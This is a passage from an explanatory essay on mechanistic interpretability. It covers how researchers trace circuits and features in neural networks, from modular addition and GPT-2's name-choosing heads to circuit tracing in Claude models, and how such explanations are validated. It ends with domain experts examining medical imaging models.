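m_nothing is the measurement when they set the circuit to its averages as well as the rest of the network. If the measurement is 3 for the whole network, 2.7 for the circuit alone and 0 for m_nothing, faithfulness is 0.9. They also try the reverse, setting only the circuit to its averages, which should remove the behaviour if the circuit includes everything that matters. A circuit of about 200 neurons for making verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is") came close to a perfect result on both tests. An engineer can make a similar check by building the supposed circuit on a bench.

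### An addition algorithm recovered in full

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with networks that do simple arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime. If the prime is 7, for example, then 3 + 5 is 8, and the remainder is 1.

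The networks had learned to place each number on a circle and to add by rotating. With a prime of 7, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. That puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. Their sum is 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the position of 1.

The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

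cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 3 and 5, this is (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97), or 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. From these the network calculates a score for each possible answer *c*:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 7)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and the frequency *k* is how many sevenths of a turn each unit represents. For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, its maximum.

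| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer a lead of 0.38, and the two together give it a lead of 1.60. A larger prime makes the extra frequencies more important. With 113, the prime in the original experiments, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies.

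The researchers confirmed the algorithm by following the waves through the network's weights and activations, and by removing waves of particular frequencies from its activity. If the explanation is right, removing a frequency that the algorithm uses should make the network's answers wrong, while removing any other should do little harm.

The explanation also accounted for grokking, the sudden jump from memorising examples to handling new ones. The rotation algorithm had been growing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers acted as noise that hampered the algorithm, and the jump came as training removed them. Most of this would not have been visible in the network's answers to new problems. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the emergence of the frequencies to a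 lottery that depends on the random starting weights.

This behaviour was relatively easy to explain because there are only 12,769 possible questions with a prime of 113, and mathematicians already understood the trigonometry. Even so, the explanation doesn't cover every network that can do the task, since different training settings can produce different algorithms.

### Twenty-six heads that choose a name

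Wang and colleagues had no such theory of how a language model chooses between John and Mary. The circuit they found in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence), direct attention away from that name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

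When Wang and colleagues set the other heads to their average outputs, these 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name. The researchers also tested whether the circuit was complete and whether it needed every head, and found gaps in their understanding.

The 87 per cent is an average. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small completed only 79.7 per cent of such sentences correctly. A circuit that reproduces the model's average preference does not explain why it gets a particular sentence wrong, which is what a repairer would most want to know.

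Wang and colleagues also switched off all the name-mover heads at once. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had previously contributed little took over the copying. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing what a component adds directly to the output with how far the output falls when they remove it. Suppose a name-mover head adds 3 to the preference for "Mary", a second head subtracts 1, and a backup head adds nothing, for a total of 2. When the name-mover is switched off, the second head has nothing to counteract, so it subtracts nothing, and the backup adds 1.8. The total falls by only 0.2, so the other two heads have made up 2.8 of the missing 3, or 93 per cent.

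De Kleer and Williams's method uses a diagram that shows every backup, but someone who finds a circuit by removing heads has to look for the backups separately. Wang and colleagues found eight backup name-movers among the 26 heads in their circuit.

### Tracing one answer in a commercial model

Attention heads are large components, and most do more than one job. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present a method that uses features instead. They train a *replacement model*, which keeps the original model's attention but replaces its neurons with features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one token.

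The replacement is only an approximation. The best one for a smaller test model predicted the same next token as that model in 50 per cent of cases, on prompts that the model got right without being very confident. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for the replacement's errors and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches exactly for that prompt, though the replacement may still compute it differently. Engineers similarly replace an amplifier's curved response with a straight line that is accurate near the operating point.

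After these changes, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, which Ameisen and colleagues can draw as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features, and those that remain explain about a fifth less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

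Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for outputting a capital hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". An engineer would recognise this as a good test because the explanation predicted the result of a change before anyone made it.

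An addition problem gave a less tidy result. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made the model add 6 and 6 for the last digit and answer 92, but it answered 91. Researchers can manipulate the two paths separately, but the explanation does not predict every answer.

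The graphs predicted the influence of one feature on another fairly well. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. But when something is changed in both models, the replacement's response differs more from the original's as the effects pass through more layers. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

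The graphs sometimes omit the most interesting part of a computation. In one test, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed the letter B passing to the output but not how the model had picked it, because that depended on attention, which the method treats as given. In another, the model refused a disguised request to write malware. Almost every node for the disguised text was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal. The graphs also show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress its features for being unable to answer.

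### The same question traced through neurons

Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, asked a chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B a similar question about Dallas. They traced the answer through the model's own neurons, so they did not need a replacement model and avoided its errors. They identified 257 neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. The groups matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model.

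When Arora and colleagues strengthened or suppressed each of the six groups, the model's leading answer changed for all but the group for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. They could also change the leading answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 questions of the same kind by adjusting just one neuron from the group for saying a capital.

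The two studies found the same steps by quite different methods, which is encouraging. But people chose the 23 neurons and the groups already knowing what the earlier study had found. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Reading the steps in between

In July 2026 Anthropic described a faster way to find intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activations at a given layer make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. It uses an average over a thousand texts:

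J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′, and E means the average. A researcher multiplies the model's activations by J_ℓ, applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into word scores, and gets a ranked list of words.

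The lens gives each word a direction in the space of activations. The *J-space* is the set of activations that one can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated middle step and got the expected answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

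The swap would also work if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answer directly. Swapping the middle concept took effect earlier in the network, typically by about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it works out the number of legs.

The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For 90 questions, they found each middle concept's direction by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time, though it was much smaller, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The figure for the outside part dropped to 6 per cent when they held the J-space part constant.

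Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The technical paper shows that such swaps often fail. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

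The swaps also show which tasks depend on the J-space. The model normally answers "Spanish" when asked to name the language of a Spanish passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it answered "French", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout, the model did almost no multi-step reasoning but still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions.

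The Jacobian lens is like a voltmeter at a test point. In de Kleer and Williams's example, measuring X showed its value but not which part had produced it. Similarly, the lens can reveal "spider" without showing which heads or neurons produced it. It can show only concepts that have a single-token name, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed the lens mathematically and found that it mostly reflects a few concepts that the model may express soon. If so, the lens may be less informative about something that affects the text much later.

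### From one token to a whole answer

The largest behaviours that researchers have traced are still small. Two-digit addition probably covers the most inputs of any behaviour in the work described here. Ameisen and colleagues mapped direct connections among the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 10,000 such problems, and most were easy to interpret. The traced behaviour that affects the longest stretch of text is probably writing a line of verse. Given a line ending in "grab it", the same model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

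Longer texts are harder because each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph in outline. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Someone would still have to connect the graphs, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A graph for the last token treats all the earlier tokens as given, even if the decision that mattered came 300 tokens before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

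Engineers save most of this work by reusing explanations. Someone who understands one adder can treat every other adder of that design as a single part. To see whether explanations of features can be reused in the same way, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature active for all twelve.

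## How can anyone tell that an explanation of a network is the right one?

An engineer can usually check an explanation of a device against the maker's diagram. If a repairer concludes that a kettle's element consists of two wires in parallel, the diagram will show whether that is right. No diagram shows how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John", because nobody designed that process. Researchers need other ways to check their explanations, and the most direct is to build a network whose workings they already know.

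### Networks with known circuits

A tool called Tracr converts a short program into weights for a transformer that carries it out, without any training. Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on the transformer and check its answer against the program. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these transformers are unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no features overlap.

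Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to contain circuits of their choice. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network and ran the program and network on the same input. Then they replaced the result of one step with its result on a different input, and made the same swap in the matching part of the network. They trained the network to give the same output as the program after such swaps. They also swapped activations in parts with no assigned step, and trained the network to keep its output unchanged. When they left out this second requirement, the unassigned parts still influenced the answer.

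Of the collection's 86 networks, one carries out a simplified version of the name-choosing circuit from GPT-2, and the others run small programs. Gupta and colleagues tried five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. A method that tests connections by intervening on them clearly beat one that learns which components it can mask. An earlier comparison, which relied on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

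Even the planted circuits may not fully explain these networks. When Gupta and colleagues set the parts outside these circuits to zero instead of swapping their activations, some outputs changed. The special training also left the networks' outputs barely sensitive to small internal changes. Methods that use this sensitivity to estimate a swap's effect may therefore have been at a disadvantage that they might not face on ordinary networks.

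*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers more methods. It includes one network trained to contain a known circuit for choosing names. On that network, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection inside the true circuit above one outside it, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing should give about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so there the benchmark measures how far the proposed circuits' behaviour departs from the whole model's, and the best score is 0.

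| How the method ranks connections | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates each swap's effect in several steps through the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Estimates the effect of substituting an average activation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learns which connections it can mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Estimates each swap's effect in one step | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Ranks at random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
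| Makes every swap and measures the effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The exact method came first on GPT-2 and last on the known circuit, where reversing its ranking would have scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. One small network is too little evidence for choosing between methods, but the table gives reason not to treat a close match with a model's behaviour as proof that a method finds the right parts.

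Later entrants have mostly competed on behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark. One team noticed that a connection's estimated effect could be positive in one sample of sentences and negative in another, and got good results by discarding these unstable connections. Several entries matched or slightly improved on the best earlier results for the name task. None of the new entries in the results table has a score on the known circuit, so the competition did not show whether their explanations were more accurate.

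### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested feature dictionaries in a similar way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations by adding up arrows like the ones for cat, car and dice, but with 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. They trained four current designs of sparse autoencoder and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

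When all the features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another recovered only three of the 3,200 features, even though it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as they seem to be in real models. The best design now recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, although all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

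The artificial problem may be harder than the real one, because random arrows in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model the same researchers studied. But the bias towards common features is still a worry for safety claims, which depend on unusual cases.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Planted answers help only with networks that were built to contain them. For any other network, researchers have to rely on tests that a correct explanation should pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass such tests.

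They used a task called XOR, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The two-neuron network that compared blood pressures can do this task. When each input is either 0 or 1, neuron A fires if only the first is 1, neuron B fires if only the second is 1, and the output adds the two neurons' signals. Another algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. The two algorithms give the same answers for all four possible pairs of inputs, so a person would have to look inside a network to tell which one it uses.

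What they see inside can also be ambiguous. Suppose a neuron simply adds the two inputs. Whether it detects "at least one" or "both" depends on where the reader draws the line between low and high:

| Inputs | Activation | Line drawn at 0.5 | Line drawn at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that still gave every right answer when the rest of the network was removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like an algorithm's steps under every swap. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms on their list,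 and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron that does no harm, since the test checks only for right answers. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count went from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and no network had just one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count, up to about four tasks, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has counted explanations this way for a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over. They add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

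### Is "blue square" one feature or two?

Lists of features have the same problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared feature dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary of 768. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally made it more accurate, so it had been incomplete.

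The larger dictionaries also merged features that the smaller ones kept separate. Suppose pictures contain red, green or blue circles, squares or triangles. Six features can describe them, three for colour and three for shape. A larger dictionary may instead have nine, one for each combination, because training rewards small total strengths. If the arrows for "blue" and "square" have length one and are at right angles, and each has a strength of 1, the total is 2. A single arrow of length one for "blue square" can represent the same square with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

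To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. It split the direction for "Albert Einstein" into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder's features accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the splits are rough. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise people to choose the size that suits their task.

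### When the translation does all the work

Researchers who guess which algorithm a network uses need a way to match the algorithm's steps to the network's activations. Mueller and colleagues tested whether two models add by carrying, as children learn to do. Adding 17 and 25 this way involves carrying a 1 from the units column, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying. If a model stores the carried digit in a particular place, copying the activations there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

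Such swaps gave the expected answer 65 per cent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44 per cent in Gemma 2 2B when made at the best layer and with the best method of locating the digit. Features from sparse autoencoders located the digit no better than the raw numbers in the residual stream did. Carrying therefore seems to describe these models only partly at best. One reason may be that they, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, use separate paths for the rough size and the last digit.

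A more flexible way of translating between activations and steps might raise the score, but too much flexibility makes the test worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that each layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps.

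A supermarket till uses a tin's barcode only to identify the tin, and gets the price from the shop's database. Similarly, if a layer's activations are different for every sentence, a powerful translator can use them to identify the sentence and work out the algorithm's next step by itself. It can then choose activations that make the rest of the network produce the required answer. The match is then perfect, even though the network contributed little more than a way to identify the sentence.

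The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using the name-choosing task and the Pythia family of language models. With a neural-network translator, the proposed algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights on sentences held back for testing, even though those models could not do the task. The largest of the models tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps of training, yet an eight-layer translator fitted it almost perfectly at every stage from the start of training.

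When the translator could only rotate the activations, its fit improved roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end. Restricting the translator this way makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks store information along straight directions. Hewitt's experiments with directions are one reason to doubt that they always do. The restriction may therefore cause researchers to miss something real, but without it they can find almost anything.

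### Tools that work on random networks

Sutter and colleagues' random models are a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial. If a tool produces equally good explanations for a trained network and a random one, the quality of those explanations is not evidence of what the network learned in training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes this comparison and states its main finding in its title.

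This result makes sense because random weights do not erase the patterns in a text. A passage full of commas will usually produce different activations from one without any, whatever the weights are. A dictionary may therefore contain a feature that responds to commas, and the label "commas" would be correct, but it would describe the text more than the network.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control, on a trained model. They kept the language model, Gemma 2 2B, as it was, and fixed or restricted parts of the dictionary at random values. In one version the features' directions were random, and in another the patterns that activate the features were. The restricted dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones:

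| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Dictionary with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version that rebuilt activations best, the directions were not completely random. Training could move each one as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a perpendicular direction learned in training, which leaves a good deal of room to learn. The other parts of the dictionary trained normally. The results still show that a high score on these four tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features, but they do not show that ordinary dictionaries are meaningless.

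### One task, several algorithms

Two kettles of the same model can be repaired from the same manual, but two networks trained on the same task may need different explanations, even if both give the right answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) is named after two algorithms that networks had learned for addition with remainders, the task that Nanda and colleagues studied.

Knowing in advance whether an explanation carries over from one network to another would save a lot of work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to find this out without first explaining either network. They alter components of one network that don't matter for the task, producing variants that should still use the same algorithm. Then they compare the variants' internal activity with that of the other network. If the other network differs from the variants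 no more than the variants differ from one another, they count the two networks as sharing an algorithm.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored as highly similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another but only 0.01 to the duplicate-finding ones.

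On the name-choosing task, similarity was high within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family, at 0.73 and 0.92, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. It also suggests that an explanation of a Pythia model with 160 million weights could apply to one with 2.8 billion. But Sun and Toneva relied on those circuits to decide which components didn't matter. If the circuits are wrong, or are only one choice among many, the comparison may be wrong too.

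### Scoring an explanation by its length

Someone who understands a device can often prove something about it without trying every case. Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed judging explanations of networks by the proofs they make possible. For example, the two-neuron network has 441 possible pairs of inputs if each arm's blood pressure is a whole number from 5 to 25. A person with no explanation of the network would have to run all 441 to prove that it always gives the difference between the two pressures.

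A person with an explanation needs only three cases for the proof. If the left arm's pressure is higher, neuron A outputs the difference and neuron B outputs 0. If the right arm's pressure is higher, neuron B outputs the difference and neuron A outputs 0. If the two pressures are equal, both neurons output 0. This proof is shorter and covers every pressure outside the range. A wrong explanation can't support it. For example, nobody can complete the proof from the claim that neuron A compares the pressures with a normal value.

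Few interesting behaviours of a language model are definite enough to prove. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use the length of a description instead:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

An explanation's corrections are what someone would have to add to it to recover what the model does. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while a copy of all the weights needs none but explains nothing. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a limit on the corrections and looking for the shortest explanation within it. They also require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild that part. "A mathematical function" is a true description of any neuron, but it isn't detailed enough to rebuild one.

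Description length gives a reason to prefer the dictionary with separate features for colour and shape over the one with a merged feature for each combination. If the nine combinations are equally common, picking one takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Picking one of three colours and then one of three shapes takes 2 × log₂ 3, which is also 3.17 bits. Describing a picture therefore takes the same number of bits with either dictionary, but the separate dictionary has only six entries to define, while the merged one has nine. With ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers would be 20 and 100. The usual training of a sparse autoencoder nevertheless favours the merged features.

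A short description may be unreadable, as with the zip file. Gauderis and colleagues therefore split the length of an explanation into the amount needed to describe the parts and their connections, which a computer could work out, and the amount needed to relate the parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader. Breaking a network down differently is an improvement only if it reduces the first amount by more than it increases the second. They prove this rule but don't apply it to a real network, and nobody yet has a good way to measure the second amount.

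### Several right answers

Engineers might reply that they too have several correct descriptions of the same device. They can describe a power supply as a 12-volt source with a 2-ohm resistance in series, or as a 6-ampere source with a 2-ohm resistance in parallel. Both descriptions predict that a 4-ohm heater connected to the supply will draw 2 amperes. The two also agree for every other heater, so engineers use whichever makes the arithmetic easier.

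The descriptions differ on what happens inside when nothing is connected. In the 12-volt version no current flows and the box stays cold. In the 6-ampere version all the current goes through the internal resistance, which gives off 6² × 2, or 72 watts. Which description is true doesn't matter to someone choosing a heater, but it does matter to someone who plans to leave the supply in a closed cupboard.

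Explanations of a network can be judged by whether they give the same answer to the question someone is asking. Méloux and colleagues mention this pragmatic view, which requires an explanation to predict and guide control but not to be the only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some disagreements are only about detail. In several studies, the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Separately trained dictionaries can also contain different features that together cover the same region of activation space. Such differences matter to someone who wants to switch off a particular feature, but not to someone who wants to know the algorithm.

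Having multiple explanations does harm when they imply different actions. An engineer who removes part of one circuit to stop a behaviour may fail because another circuit takes over, much as GPT-2's backup name-movers did. Explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input may also differ on untested inputs, which a safety claim has to cover.

De Kleer and Williams's method chose among the remaining diagnoses by measuring where they predicted different values. Hu and colleagues recommend the same approach for networks and give an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, a region in each half of its brain stays active. Each side might sustain its own activity, the two might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity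 had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, the two results pointed to partly independent backups, each able to restore the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

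## What have doctors, chess masters and scientists learned from models of their own fields?

In most studies where domain experts examine a learned model, their task is only to name what the model responds to, not to explain how it computes an answer. Someone who discovers that a kettle switches off in response to steam still has to find the channel, the disc and the switch that make this happen. But knowing what a model responds to can be useful by itself. If a skin-cancer app reacts to the colour balance of a photograph, doctors need to know that, even if nobody has found the neurons responsible.

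### What changes a skin-cancer verdict

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, studied five programs that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps for the public. Such programs are usually explained with a saliency map, which highlights the areas of a picture that most influenced the result. The map doesn't show whether a highlighted mole mattered for its colour, its outline or its pattern.

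DeGrave and colleagues used *counterfactual* images instead. They trained a second network to make two realistic altered versions of each photograph, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. If the malignant version has a darker mole and more brown spots on the surrounding skin, then darkness and spots both make the program more likely to classify a mole as melanoma. This inference holds only if the second network leaves irrelevant features unchanged. An earlier version of the technique altered them too, so DeGrave and colleagues changed how the network was trained.

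Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of these pairs and recorded every difference they saw. They viewed the pairs in random order and under blinded conditions, which made it harder for their expectations to affect the results.

For all five programs, the difference they noted most often was darker pigment in the mole. Dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. One program, ModelDerm, instead tended to judge darker moles benign, but only in pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. It had not been trained on such pictures. Some programs also responded to irregular networks of pigment, as dermatologists do. Others responded to the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, so a change of camera or lighting could change the verdict on the same mole.

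These findings are more useful than a saliency map because they suggest what might go wrong and how to test for it. But the dermatologists could record only what they could see and name. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a barely visible change might greatly affect a verdict, and that how often an attribute appears depends partly on what the second network tends to alter.

### When the specialists run out of suspects

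Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that ordinary neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from scans very well, although radiologists widely believe this is almost impossible. The researchers measured success by the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On chest X-rays from several hospitals, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99.

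The researchers then used their medical knowledge to list possible causes and tested them one by one:

| Possible cause | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Several causes together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 |
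| Bone density | Remove the information about bone from the X-ray | at least 0.94 for Black patients |

None of these accounted for the networks' success. No single part of the image did either, since the networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They also did well when a filter had removed so much of the image that people could no longer make out any anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks were using.

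De Kleer and Williams's program can find a fault by elimination because the circuit diagram lists every component that could be at fault. Nobody has a list of everything in an X-ray that might differ between groups of people, so specialists can rule out every feature they think of and still not know which one the model uses. A hospital that wants to stop a diagnostic model from using race therefore can't remove the signal, because nobody has located it.

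The answer may also vary with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less well and did not work reliably across hospitals. Their limited success in predicting race seemed to come from other characteristics that happened to be more common in one group than another.

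### From a clue to a hypothesis about eyes

Doctors also knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a model that does this with an AUC of 0.93. Clinicians built it from 84,743 photographs without writing any code. When they tested it on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre, it was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes, but for only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit that provides the sharpest vision. This comparison works like a lesion experiment, and it suggests that the model relies partly on the fovea.

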